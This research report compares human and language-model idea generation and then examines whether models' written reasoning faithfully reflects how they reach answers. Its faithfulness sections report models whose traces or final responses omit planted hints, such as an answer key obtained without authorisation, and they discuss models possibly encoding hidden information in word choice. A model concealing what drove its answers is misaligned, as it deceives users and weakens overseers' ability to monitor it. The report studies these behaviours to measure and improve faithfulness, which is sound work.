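An older measure of flexibility divides the number of categories in a list by the number of answers. Stevenson, Smal and colleagues (2022) used it in *Putting GPT-3's Creativity to the (Alternative Uses) Test* to compare 42 students with GPT-3, a language model from 2020. When the task was to list uses for a tin can, the students' lists were more flexible on average. GPT-3's scores varied more from list to list and had almost no correlation with the temperature setting (0.04). But this measure ignores order. A list of three building uses followed by three breaking uses scores 2/6, and so does a list of six uses that alternates between building and breaking, though the first changes category once and the second changes five times.

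### Memory search as foraging

When people name animals, they tend to name related ones in runs, such as several pets followed by several sea creatures. Hills, Jones and Todd (2012), in *Optimal Foraging in Semantic Memory*, compare this with an animal feeding on berry bushes. Each bush, or patch, yields less as the animal strips it, and at some point the animal would get food faster by walking to another.

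A result from ecology called the marginal value theorem gives the best moment to leave. If a forager collects $g(t)$ items in $t$ seconds on a patch and needs $t_B$ seconds on average to reach the next one, its overall rate is

$$R(t) = \frac{g(t)}{t + t_B}.$$

This rate is highest if the forager leaves when the patch's current yield, $g'(t)$, has fallen to $R(t)$. Suppose thinking of a new category of animal takes 6 seconds, and the first four animals in it then take 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds. Someone who leaves after two animals names 0.22 animals a second. Leaving after three raises this to 0.23, and leaving after four lowers it to 0.19. The fourth animal isn't worth waiting for, because it takes 8 seconds and someone who always leaves after three averages one every 4.3 seconds.

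Hills and colleagues gave 141 students three minutes to type animal names. The students tended to name several related animals, such as pets, before switching to another group. The timing of these switches was consistent with the marginal value theorem, which predicts that a foraging animal will leave a patch when its rate of finding food there falls to its average rate across all patches. Students who followed the theorem more closely named more animals.

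The same pattern can arise without any decision to leave a cluster. In *Human memory search as a random walk in a semantic network* and later in *Random walks on semantic networks can resemble optimal foraging*, Abbott, Austerweil and Griffiths simulated a walker that moves at random between associated words. Pets have many links to other pets, so the walker tends to stay among them for a while before leaving. If it names each animal only on its first visit, its pauses grow as it uses up the cluster, because it spends more and more time revisiting animals it has already named.

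Jones, Hills and Todd (2015), in *Hidden Processes in Structural Representations*, replied that the comparison was confounded because the network came from people's free associations. People search their memories to produce those associations, so the network may already contain traces of the process that the walk was supposed to replace. The objection is reasonable, but it doesn't show that people forage. According to *Towards a path dependent account of category fluency*, the two theories give "paradoxically identical results" when used to predict where people switch. So even for people, the order of a list doesn't show which process produced it.

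### Why response times don't carry over to models

Psychologists can at least time people's answers. People usually pause longer before changing category, so researchers can use the pauses to check where they have drawn the boundaries. For example, *Context-Aware Automatic Coding of Category Fluency Using LLMs* describes a method that uses a language model to help divide Hills and colleagues' lists into groups. The students paused longer at the boundaries the method found, although it used only the words.

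A language model's timing does not show how it searches for the next animal. Each token goes through the same number of layers, whether the next animal is obvious or rare. The delay between two animals depends mainly on how many tokens their names contain and how busy the computer is. A model can in a sense pause by writing a reasoning trace, but a plain list of animals contains no such pauses. Researchers who want to compare people with models on the same measure can therefore use only the words and their order.

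### From a list to a profile of jumps

Nath and colleagues designed a measure that uses only the words in the lists. They collected lists from 220 students in Amsterdam, who had ten minutes each for a brick and a paperclip and two minutes for animals. They also ran eight models, including GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3, Gemini 1.0 Pro and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, five times at each of 11 temperatures, producing 440 sets of lists. Because a time limit barely constrains a model, they asked each model for as many answers as people had given on average.

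The method has five steps:

1. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of 1,024 numbers.
2. A clustering program groups all the different answers to a task into categories. It produced 26 categories for the brick, 28 for the paperclip and 15 for the animals.
3. Each answer after the first gets a 1 if its category differs from that of the answer before it, and a 0 otherwise.
4. It gets another 1 if its similarity to the answer before it falls below a threshold, and a 0 otherwise.
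5. The answer counts as a jump only if both values are 1.

The similarity check is there because the categories are crude. "Piercing" and "ring" as uses for a paperclip can land in different categories, but few people would call the move from one to the other a change of theme. Adding up the jumps gives a cumulative profile, as in this invented example for a brick:

| Answer | New category? | Similarity below threshold? | Jump | Profile |
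|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break a window | | | | |
| Build a doll's house | yes | yes | 1 | 1 |
| Prop up a doll's house | yes | no | 0 | 1 |
| Use as a coaster | yes | yes | 1 | 2 |

The jumps are 1, 0, 1 and the profile is 1, 1, 2. A steep profile means frequent changes of theme.

Nath and colleagues set the threshold by comparing the program's jumps with those the first author had marked by hand in the brick lists. They required the program to detect at least 80% of the real jumps and to wrongly count at most 20% of the other transitions as jumps. Errors at that rate would make lists look more alike than they are. In a list of 18 answers, which has 17 transitions, the program would count an average of 6.4 jumps if 5 were real and 12.4 if 15 were real, so a real difference of ten would shrink to six.

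They then sorted the human lists into three groups, using the first 18 answers of each. Persistent lists of uses had 7 to 12 jumps, mixed ones 12 to 16 and flexible ones 15 to 18. Eighteen answers allow at most 17 jumps, so the top figure seems to be an error. Flexible lists of animals had 6 to 11 jumps, so the labels are relative to each task. They assigned each model's list to the group with the most similar profile.

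### What the jumps showed

Students who jumped a lot on the brick tended to do so on the paperclip as well, with a correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.22 for the models. One object therefore accounts for about 18% of the variation on the other among students and about 5% among models. The confidence intervals overlap slightly (0.22 to 0.58 and 0.12 to 0.31), so it isn't certain that models are less consistent. But Llama and Gemini clearly changed, from mostly persistent on the brick to mostly flexible on the paperclip, so a label such as "a flexible model" may not hold for a different object.

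For both objects, the models made about as many jumps as people did, but they were much more persistent than people when naming animals. Temperature had no detectable effect on jumps in the lists of uses.

The meaning of the jump signal depends on why the items are in that order. Nath and colleagues excluded two models from the animal task because they listed animals alphabetically. A list that runs aardvark, albatross, alligator, ant goes from a mammal to a bird to a reptile to an insect, and would probably count as three jumps. A model that produced this list would look very flexible, even though it was following alphabetical order rather than exploring kinds of animal.

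The researchers also had a program rate how original the uses were. People's persistent and flexible lists were similarly original, but the models' flexible lists were more original than their persistent ones. This may mean that models get their original ideas by changing category, while people can also get them by staying with one. The evidence for this is rather thin. The lists came from only eight models, and lists from the same model are not independent. If two or three of the models were both more original and more flexible for unrelated reasons, the pooled lists would show the same association. For people, finding no significant difference with roughly 100 lists per object doesn't establish that the two routes are equally good.

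Several other limits matter, most of which Nath and colleagues raise themselves:

- The same embedding model supplied both the categories and the similarities, so the similarity check can't correct for that model's own quirks.
- There were only two objects, and each answer could belong to only one category, so "throw a brick to make a noise" had to count as either throwing or making noise.
- The program rated originality but not usefulness, which favours silly answers such as using a brick as a ribbon.
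- The brick is a standard item in creativity research, and lists of uses for it were probably in the training data.

Contamination is a realistic worry, because when Stevenson and colleagues gave GPT-3 other creativity problems, some answers seemed to come word for word from journal articles or manuals. A model that recalls a published list of brick uses would reproduce the writer's jumps between ideas.

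The models also date from 2023 and 2024, so the results are weak evidence of how often current systems jump. The method is still useful because it treats people and models alike. However, it could be validated against response times only in people, who paused longer at jumps. There was no independent check for the models.

### Newer comparisons of people and models

In *Comparing Semantic Navigation in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026), Paris-Colombo, Cabral-Carvalho and Toro-Hernández compared animal lists from 82 people with lists from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. To make the models' lists more varied, they ran each model at eight temperatures and asked it to answer as someone in each of 30 occupations. The models had no time limit, so the researchers drew the length of each model's list from the lengths of the human lists.

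They measured how far each new animal moved the embedding of the list up to that point, and how far the animals lay from the list's average embedding. People took larger steps and ranged more widely than all three models. People's steps were also less predictable by an entropy measure, but this measure is hard to interpret because it labels each step long or short relative to the median of its own list, so about half the steps in any list are long.

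Changing the temperature could bring a model close to people on one measure at a time. Paris-Colombo and colleagues conclude that no setting matched people on all three measures, but Gemini at a temperature of 0.6 may be an exception. They report that it matched people on step size and range, and their wording leaves unclear whether it also matched on entropy. A match means only that the test found no significant difference, with about 30 lists per setting. The role-play is another complication, since a model pretending to be a chef may list only animals that people eat.

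A model can produce less exploratory lists than people do without producing less original ideas. *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT-4o with 81 psychology students. The researchers built networks of associated concepts from word-listing tasks and measured properties such as the number of steps between concepts. In people, shorter paths tend to go with more original ideas. ChatGPT-4o had a more rigid network than the less creative students, yet the uses it suggested for objects were more original than theirs. We therefore can't assume that the link between network organisation and originality found in people also holds for a model.

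In *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined discussions instead of lists. Teams of three or six people, or three or six copies of a model, worked on problems such as plastic waste and staff turnover. Five people rated 4,541 ideas from model teams and 341 from human teams without knowing the source. The model teams averaged 0.297 on creativity, calculated as novelty times usefulness, and the human teams averaged 0.151.

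The researchers then treated each discussion as a path through embedding space, with one point per turn. Discussions that stayed close to a central theme led to less creative ideas in both groups. With the other features held constant, a discussion one standard deviation more centred on its theme produced ideas rated about 0.40 standard deviations lower in model teams and 0.46 lower in human teams. One highly rated model discussion moved from economic incentives to blockchain, then to biotechnology and living organisms, while a poorly rated one on the same problem kept refining a single concept.

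Other features predicted creativity in only one group, so the same path on a plot can indicate creativity in one group but little in the other. Human teams did better when each turn closely followed the one before (a coefficient of 0.23) and when the discussion often changed direction (0.21). For model teams, the similarity of successive turns made no significant difference. They did better when the turns were widely spread (0.23) but the path was short (−0.12) and its maximum distance was small (−0.28).

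Hu and colleagues describe these as differences in mechanism, which goes further than the data support. The path features alone account for 8.6% of the variation in creativity among model teams and 11.6% among human teams. Their relationship with creativity is also a correlation. A team with a good early idea may range widely because the idea opens up new topics, in which case the range is a result of the creativity.

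The discussion may also leave out most of what a reasoning model does. Changing how the discussion was organised changed GPT-4.1's average creativity by up to 0.096, but changed that of o3, a reasoning model, by only 0.023 at its high reasoning setting. Hu and colleagues suggest that o3 already deliberates before it responds. If so, some of its exploration happens in a reasoning trace that the plotted path doesn't include.

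### Looking inside a model as it names animals

Lacosse, Duarte and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Human-like Strategies for Semantic Memory Foraging in Large Language Models*, took an early step from studying lists to studying activations. They fed animal lists written by people into language models and found that the models gave low probabilities to the animals at which people switched category. In September, Leckie, Todd and Foster (2026), in *Signatures of Semantic Search in the Activations of Large Language Models*, instead examined models as they wrote their own lists.

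The researchers asked five open-weight models of 2 to 9 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, to name as many animals as they could. Each model produced 100 lists. The researchers sorted the animals using an extended version of a standard set of categories, in which an alligator counts as both a reptile and a water animal. They recorded a switch when an animal shared no category with the one before it. The average run between switches was 2.2 to 3.2 animals long, depending on the model.

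All five models gave lower probabilities to the animals they switched to than to those that continued a run. This roughly parallels people's longer pauses when they switch, and it doesn't depend on timing.

The researchers then used the Jacobian lens, which converts the activations at an intermediate layer into a score for each word. A high score means the model is inclined to produce that word or something related to it. For instance, "red" may score highly while a model is completing a sentence about the fourth planet from the sun. No ready-made lens existed for one of the Llama models, so this part covers only four models.

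At each point in a list, Leckie and colleagues counted how many of the 25 highest-scoring words were animals in the current category that the model hadn't yet named. When fewer remained, the model was more likely to switch categories, as the foraging theory predicts. In the middle layers, the correlation between this count and switching was between −0.33 and −0.41.

Some of this is unsurprising, because a model that has named most of the farm animals has few left to name. The researchers therefore compared the supply among the 25 activated words with the number of animals remaining in the whole category. The activated words predicted switching better in every model but Qwen. This held in most layers of the largest model, Gemma-2-9B, but only in the last fifth of the network in the smaller Gemma and Llama. Scores in those late layers are close to the model's actual output, so the result nearly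 amounts to the observation that a model switches when it is no longer about to name another animal of the same kind. The evidence for a separate internal patch that runs out is therefore good for Gemma-2-9B and modest for the other models.

The score for the category word "water" rose as a model approached a switch to water animals, peaked at the switch and then declined. Scores for other category words also tended to rise beforehand, though less, and then dropped sharply. Leckie and colleagues suggest that categories compete and one is selected. That would be closer to search, in the sense of weighing alternatives, than anything in the list itself. But the scores are averages over many switches, so they can't confirm this. The average would look the same whether several unselected categories rose together before every switch or a different one rose each time.

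### Changing the switching rate

Activations could correlate with switches without influencing what the model names next, so the researchers changed the activations while the models were writing. They looked for one direction in activation space that distinguished moments just before a switch from moments just before another animal of the same kind. In pairs containing one moment of each type, the best layer's activations in Gemma-2-9B identified the one before the switch 72% of the time. The researchers tested this on categories they hadn't used to find the direction, so the result can't depend only on particular animals.

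They then added a multiple of that direction to the activations $h$ at one layer:

$$h \leftarrow h + s\,r\,\hat d.$$

Here $\hat d$ is the direction scaled to length 1, $r$ is the usual size of the activations at that layer, and $s$ is the strength. A positive $s$ should cause more switching and a negative $s$ less. For most of the models, $s$ was 0.5 or −0.5, so the change was half the usual size of the activations.

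In layer 26 of Gemma-2-9B, the positive push raised the switch rate from 0.29 to 0.70, and the negative push lowered it to 0.07. In each model's most responsive layers, pushes along the chosen direction had a significantly larger effect than random pushes of the same size. Results varied a good deal between layers, and Llama-3.1-8B responded only weakly to the negative push.

In the lists that the researchers print, the model wrote "Wolf, Sloth, Octopus, Owl, Jellyfish" when it switched more. When it switched less, it kept to horses, dogs, cows and similar animals but began to repeat itself, and the 21 names printed include only ten different animals. Some of the drop in switching therefore comes from repetition, so the low switch rate doesn't mean that the model searched farm animals more thoroughly.

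Leckie and colleagues could also push a model towards a chosen category. Adding the average direction for the animals in that category made Gemma-2-9B switch to it up to 68% of the time, but this was in a layer near the output, where adding the direction is close to raising the scores of those words directly. Adding the direction for a single category word, such as "water", worked up to 45% of the time, and for most models it worked best in the middle or later-middle layers. The second result is better evidence that the model uses something like a category to choose its next animal.

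These experiments found that, in these models, a signal builds up in the activations before a switch, and that changing this signal alters how often the model switches. No list could have shown either result.

These findings don't settle the older dispute between foraging and a random walk. A random walk with no strategy also runs out of unnamed animals nearby before it leaves the area. The switching direction might reflect a decision to explore or general uncertainty about the next word, which is high at the same moments. Leckie and colleagues say it remains open whether the resemblance to people is superficial. A language model's own tendency to switch may also be weak. In *Towards a path dependent account of category fluency*, a model generating lists by itself needed an additional cue to move to a new category.

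### From naming animals to solving problems

Leckie and colleagues tested five small models and say they don't know whether larger ones behave the same way. Larger models may have learned other ways to organise a list, and these five already differ considerably.

The task itself is a bigger obstacle, because any animal the model hasn't yet named is a correct answer, and the model never has to reject a candidate because it fails. On a difficult mathematics problem, most candidates fail, and the solver has to recognise which ones. Being able to change category at the right time would help a solver produce candidates but not judge them.

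The method also relies on two convenient features of animal naming. Psychologists already had a list of categories, and many animal names are a single token, which suits a lens that scores one token at a time. Nobody has a comparable list of approaches to an unsolved problem, and an approach such as "try induction on the number of vertices" takes several tokens. Embeddings would be a poor substitute for such a list, because two proofs can share most of their vocabulary and rest on different ideas.

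A model working on a hard problem may also spread its search over thousands of tokens of reasoning. It might switch approaches because of a failed calculation several pages earlier, which the activations before the next word would only partly reflect. The approaches it tried may be easier to find in its written reasoning, if that reasoning records them reliably.

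## Written reasoning as evidence of process

A reasoning trace can contain rejected candidates, checks and changes of approach that a list of final answers leaves out. Whether it is good evidence of how the model reached its answer depends on how the trace and the answer are related.

### Validity, faithfulness and causal use

A trace is valid if its steps support the answer, and faithful if they report what determined the answer. The model makes causal use of the trace if changing the steps would change the answer. A trace can have any one of these properties without the other two, as in these invented answers to 27 + 58:

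| How the model gets its answer | Trace | Valid | Faithful | Causal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It has memorised 85 | 7 + 8 = 15, carry the 1, 2 + 5 + 1 = 8, so 85 | yes | no | no |
| It has memorised 85 | I remember this sum, so 85 | no | yes | no |
| The user suggested 95, so it writes working that leads there and copies the result | 7 + 8 = 15, carry the 1, 2 + 5 + 1 = 9, so 95 | no | no | yes |

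A grader who checks the steps would accept only the first trace, which played no part in producing the answer.

Models can also give correct answers without ever writing a valid reasoning trace. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) trained small models, about the size of GPT-2, on artificial school mathematics problems whose working a program can check. With ordinary training, correct answers and valid traces nearly always went together on familiar problems, but less often on problems that needed more steps. Other models were trained on traces swapped between unrelated problems. They still answered 82% of familiar problems correctly but never wrote a valid trace, so they must have reached those answers in some way that the text did not describe. Commercial models don't learn from swapped traces, so this result shows that such a mismatch can happen but not how often it does.

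### Planting a hint

Researchers can test whether a reasoning trace is faithful only if they know something that determined the answer. One way is to put that influence in the prompt themselves. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added misleading cues to prompts, for example by attributing an answer to an authority. The cues changed models' answers, but the written explanations didn't mention them. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) used six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time.

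These figures come from *Lie to Me*, in which Young (2026) repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models and 498 multiple-choice questions. Each hint pointed to a wrong option. One attributed that option to a Stanford professor, another to the model itself in an earlier conversation, and another to an answer key accessed without authorisation. Young counted a hint as influential if the model gave the hinted answer with it and a different answer without it. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the trace relied on the hint.

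The hints written as text changed 10,276 answers, and in 69.7% of these cases the trace included an acknowledgement of the hint. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Among hint types, it was 79.4% for the stolen answer key and 35.5% for the earlier conversation.

The rates depend heavily on how the researcher judges acknowledgement. Young also used a method that first searched for key phrases and sent only the unclear cases to three other models. This raised the overall rate to 82.6%, and the rate for the professor hint from 53.9% to 97.3%. A phrase search counts any mention of the professor, even if the trace then justifies the answer on other grounds, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the trace depended on the hint. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study and 39% in 2025, but Young used more explicit hints and broader criteria, so the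 rise isn't evidence that the model became more faithful.

Some of the switches may have had nothing to do with the hint. Young's sixth hint only moved the wrong option to the top of the list, and 186 of 5,976 answers switched to it. If run-to-run variation alone would have caused that many switches, then 186 of the 650 switches after the earlier-conversation hint might not have been due to the hint, and a faithful trace would not have included it as a reason. If none of those 186 traces mentioned the hint, the acknowledgement rate for the rest would be about 50% instead of 35.5%. Running each question several times without a hint would show how often answers change anyway.

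Readers who see only the final response miss most acknowledgements of the hint. By a rough keyword count, 87.5% of the traces mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final responses did. The figures for GPT-OSS-120B were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young describes this as suppression, though a short response leaves out most of the trace anyway. Some providers show users only a summary of the trace, which could also omit the hint. In 2026, developers also reported that traces had become harder to read as evidence of how their models work.

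A hint experiment tests only the influence that the researcher planted. A trace could mention every hint and still be wrong about everything else. A hint can also affect the answer through a trace that never mentions it, as in the third example in the table, so an omission doesn't show that the model ignored its own working. Nwadike and colleagues cite work by Zaman and Srivastava that criticises faithfulness tests for confusing the two.

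### Cutting the trace short

Causal use is easier to test, because a researcher can change the trace directly. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut off a model's reasoning traces after each sentence and asked for an answer. On three sets of school science questions, the trace changed the final answer less than 10% of the time. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, it changed the answer more than 60% of the time. Without a trace, the model got between 82% and 96% of the science questions right, but only 28% of the algebra problems. With a trace, its algebra score rose to 43%.

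A reasoning trace can influence answers without improving them. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, accuracy was 42% without a trace and 43% with one, yet the answers depended on the trace more than they did on any other task except AQuA. Lanham and colleagues also replaced the traces with rows of dots. This did not raise accuracy, so the extra tokens alone do not explain the gains from real traces.

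Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, applied the method to three newer open-weight models, whose traces were much longer than the 2023 traces of about four sentences each. They kept only traces that considerably raised the model's confidence in the correct answer. In traces from gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, this confidence usually jumped at a single sentence, and the largest increase was typically 4.6 times the second largest. This point, which they call the commitment boundary, came after 13% to 23% of the tokens for a Gemma model and 43% to 68% for gpt-oss-20b. The models often went on to express doubt and recheck their work, but the answer hardly changed. Scalena and colleagues call this later text epiphenomenal, meaning it has no effect on the answer.

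Their own second experiment suggests that this is too strong. They altered some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on AIME 2025 problems, either before the boundary (with the rest of the trace removed) or after it (with everything before it intact):

| Share of numbers altered | Answer unchanged, altered before the boundary | Answer unchanged, altered after it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
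| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The text before the boundary clearly matters more, but the model doesn't ignore the text after it, since altering half of the later numbers still changed 28% of the answers. The later text is redundant when it is correct, but errors in it can make the answer wrong. A check that finds no mistake also leaves the answer unchanged, so cutting it off would make it look useless.

Cutting a trace also removes information that the model may need, whether or not the missing steps describe its real process. *CRoS* (2026) reports on two methods that trained models to do well on such tests by rewarding them when their answers changed after part of the trace was removed. The models learned to write less informative traces. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged that 27% and 30% of these traces explicitly derived the answer, compared with 74% for the method that the paper proposes. Training can therefore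 make a model depend more on its trace, by these measures, while making the trace less useful to a reader.

### Altering the trace

In another experiment, Lanham and colleagues inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there. One problem asked for 24% of 30%, and the model's original trace correctly gave 7.2%. After the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the trace, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options. It then chose 4.67% instead of 7.2%, so it had evidently used the altered step.

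A model's answer may change when a worked solution is altered simply because the altered text includes the final answer. Garcia (2026) points out in *The Last Word Often Wins* that worked solutions in common benchmarks end with a line such as "The answer is 24". When he introduced errors into the last third of these solutions, the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B fell by 76 percentage points. With the answer line removed, the same kind of errors lowered accuracy by only 4 points, from 96% to 92%, which suggests that the first test had mostly detected where the answer was written.

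He also gave models correct working that ended with a wrong answer. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters followed the wrong answer in 63% to 100% of cases, compared with 30% for a 14-billion-parameter model and about 1% for a 32-billion-parameter model. For small models, a large effect from altering the end of a trace may therefore only show that they copy the last line. The working came from the benchmark, so these experiments test how a model reads finished working, which may differ from how it uses working as it writes.

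The same problem may affect Scalena and colleagues' results, because the numbers they altered before the boundary could include the answer. If the answer appeared there once and the model copied it, 80% of answers would survive when 20% of the numbers changed, and 50% would survive when half changed. In fact, 61% and 27% survived, so copying could explain some of the loss but probably not all.

An unchanged answer is also ambiguous, because the model may have ignored the altered step or may have noticed the error and corrected it. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes experiments in which models sometimes gave the right answer after a corrupted trace, even when the researchers had removed the question. The models couldn't have solved the problem again from the question, so they must have recovered the answer from the faulty trace. Larger models did this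 more often.

Garcia recommends first measuring the model's accuracy on the question alone. If accuracy is the same with and without the trace, an answer that stays the same when the trace is altered is no evidence about the steps, because the model could have answered from the question. If the trace makes a large difference to accuracy, it is reasonable to alter each part in turn, with and without the line that states the answer.

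### How a model explains an addition

In 2025, researchers examined the activations of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59, and found two sets of components working in parallel. One added a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get a sum near 92. The other computed the last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9, and the two results combined to give 95.

When asked how it got the answer, the model said it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The explanation is valid but not faithful, because the model's activations showed no such procedure. The model gave the textbook explanation because it had learned to explain sums from human-written text. It had learned to calculate them through whatever parameter adjustments improved its predictions, and nothing in training forced its explanations to match its calculations.

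The same explanation would probably be wrong for other models too. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* reports that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a helix and add them with a version of the Clock method. Nikankin and colleagues found a collection of heuristics instead, and neither method involves carrying a digit.

In the addition case, the model wrote its explanation after the answer, so the explanation couldn't have influenced the answer. If the model had first written out the sum column by column, it might really have carried the 1 on the page and read the answer from there. The case is often taken as evidence against reasoning traces, but it shows only that a model can describe its own calculation wrongly, not how often working written before an answer is wrong in the same way.

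### Counting guesses and reversals

A model may write in its trace that it is abandoning one approach and trying another. Counting words such as "wait" or "alternatively" is the simplest way to measure this search, but it would overstate how many alternatives the model seriously considered. Scalena and colleagues found that such language is common after the commitment boundary, when the answer rarely changes.

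They measured changes of answer instead. After each sentence they made the model answer at once, and compared its confidence with a threshold halfway between its confidence with no trace, $p_0$, and with the full trace, $p_n$:

$$\tau = p_0 + \tfrac{1}{2}(p_n - p_0).$$

If $p_0$ is 0.2 and $p_n$ is 0.9, the threshold is 0.55. A "mid-guess" is an answer that the model gave with confidence above the threshold but that differed from its final answer. Each distinct mid-guess counts as an answer that the model considered and dropped.

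On MATH-500, many of gpt-oss-20b's traces went straight to the final answer, while a good proportion contained one or more mid-guesses. The traces with mid-guesses averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 for the others. Traces for the same problem also tended to share mid-guesses. For a typical pair, 71% of the mid-guesses in either trace appeared in both. Drawing ten traces may therefore add much less breadth than one might expect, because the model often repeats the same wrong answers.

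Mid-guesses are answers rather than approaches, and one approach can lead to several answers. A model that makes three different slips in the same calculation could produce three mid-guesses, while a model that tries induction and then a proof by contradiction might produce none. Forcing an early answer may also create guesses the model would not have made otherwise. For example, if a problem asks for $x + y$ and the model has to answer just after finding $x$, it might confidently give the value of $x$, which is a partial result and not a rejected hypothesis.

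To find out whether breadth helps, researchers also have to account for the difficulty of the problems. Models are likely to make more guesses on hard problems, where they also fail more often. In this invented example, traces with three guesses do better on both kinds of problem:

| | Correct on easy problems | Correct on hard problems | Share of traces on easy problems | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
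| One guess | 90% | 20% | 90% | 83% |
| Three guesses | 95% | 40% | 10% | 46% |

The last column does not show that considering more answers does harm, although it seems to when read alone. A fairer test would sample many traces for each problem and compare that problem's broader traces with its narrower ones. Scalena and colleagues kept only traces that had raised the model's confidence in the correct answer, so their results can't settle the question. Even the fairer test would leave some doubt about cause, since a model may make a second guess because its first attempt went wrong.

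### Scoring the process

Nwadike and colleagues argue that tests of reasoning should score the trace as well as the answer. A wrong answer alone doesn't show where a solution failed, and outside researchers usually can't examine the activations of commercial models. They compare this with the physicist Stephen Hawking, who could still reason after he lost his speech but needed a device for others to follow his reasoning. A trace can also take forms that are easier to check than prose, such as a program that a tester can run, a formal proof they can verify or a log of an agent's tool calls they can repeat.

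For validity, they propose two scores. Suppose there are $N$ traces, $c_j$ of the $T_j$ steps in trace $j$ pass a check, and $m$ of the traces have no step that fails. The step validity rate (SVR) is the average share of valid steps, and the verified solution rate (VSR) is the share of traces in which every step is valid:

$$\text{SVR} = \frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{c_1}{T_1} + \dots + \frac{c_N}{T_N}\right), \qquad \text{VSR} = \frac{m}{N}.$$

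The share of valid steps in a trace can differ widely from the share of traces in which every step is valid. If each step in a 20-step trace has an independent 95% chance of being valid, the first score averages 95% but the second is only 36%. A third score is the share of deliberate changes to the steps that alter the answer as expected. Nwadike and colleagues call this a measure of faithfulness, but in this report's terms it measures causal use.

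Where no program can check the steps, a language model usually has to judge them, and its scores need testing too. Doleh, Somers and Chinnam (2026), in *Construct Validity of AI-Administered Cognitive Assessment*, examined nine scales on which a model rates how another model handled a task, with six ratings per scale. Cronbach's alpha measures how well such ratings agree, and 0.7 is a common minimum. In an early version, alpha was 0.008 for "complexity handling" and 0.026 for "hallucination control", so the ratings within each scale were practically unrelated. Responses also lost points on another scale for not using tools when none were available. After several revisions, alpha was at least 0.77 on all nine scales. This agreement still doesn't show that the ratings measure process, because the judging model is given only the text of the response.

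The main objection to process-based scoring is that a trace is itself an output, so scoring it adds to the record of what the system wrote without showing what the system computed. Two models could write the same valid trace but reach the answer in different ways, and Block's machine could store the working for every problem along with the answer. The rules that models stated for the ConceptARC puzzles have the same weakness. Nwadike and colleagues accept that traces can be unfaithful, but reply that researchers should measure and improve faithfulness instead of giving up on traces.

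A model's written reasoning is an output that also serves as working memory, because each written step stays in the input. This matters most on tasks that need more sequential steps than the model can carry out in a single pass through the network. The model can reuse activations from earlier tokens, but within each pass information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. A result from the last layer can return to the first only as a written token. If a model reliably solves problems that are too long for one pass, and has not memorised the answers, some of its computation must rely on the written text.

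It is hard to prove that a problem is too long for a model to solve without writing, since even a 15-layer network might in principle combine thousands of cup swaps in one pass. But a tester can compare a model's results with and without written reasoning. If the model almost never solves a type of problem without writing and nearly always solves it with writing, the text very probably helps produce the answer.

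Evidence that a model uses its reasoning trace to reach an answer does not show that the trace is faithful. A model could in theory use its choice of words to encode information that no reader would recognise. Lanham and colleagues looked for this by rewording traces and found that accuracy stayed about the same, though they tested only a 2023 model with short traces. A trace can also record every intermediate result accurately and still omit why the model chose that approach. The model might have remembered a solution or followed a hint in the prompt.

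## What internal measurements can establish

Any computation a model doesn't write down is missing from its reasoning trace but has to pass through its activations. Researchers can record the activations while the model runs, or intervene by changing them and observing the effect on the output. Recording shows what information is present at some point in the network, and intervening can show whether the model uses it. For example, researchers changed a model's activations and altered how often it switched categories while naming animals.

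### Why recording isn't enough

A program might be able to read a sentence's tense from a model's activations even if tense has no effect on the model's answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers catalogued a great deal of such information between 2016 and 2019, and urges care about what its presence proves.

Recordings can also suggest the wrong design. Neuroscientists often judge a model of the brain by how well its activations predict those of real neurons. In *System Identification of Neural Systems*, Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) replaced the brain with an image-recognition network whose design they knew. They then compared six candidate models, one of which had the same design. For several layers, a wrong candidate made the best predictions. Some recordings from ResNet18, which has no feedback connections, matched a recurrent network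 (one that feeds its activations back into itself) better than another ResNet18. A researcher who trusted the score would have wrongly inferred that the recorded network had feedback connections. A second comparison method ranked the right design first, though sometimes only narrowly.

Interventions can mislead too, depending on what replaces the original activations. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked a small language model to choose between two capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced its preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with those from questions about other capitals also had almost no effect, because the activations were nearly the same for every question. The model's preference depended on these neurons, but there was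 no sign that they carried information about a particular capital.

### Copying activations between two runs

An interchange intervention replaces activations with those from another real input that calls for a different answer. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, a preprint, used it on small recurrent networks that read six binary digits and report whether the number of 1s is odd. One such intervention could go as follows:

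1. The network reads the base digits 110, which contain an even number of 1s.
2. In a separate run, it reads the donor digits 100, which contain an odd number.
3. The researchers copy the donor activations of some hidden units into the base run and leave the other units alone.
4. The network reads three more digits, 010, and answers.

Without step 3, the network has read 110010 and should answer "odd". After step 3, if the copied units carry the running result, it should answer "even", as if it had read 100010. The intervention succeeds if the network answers "even".

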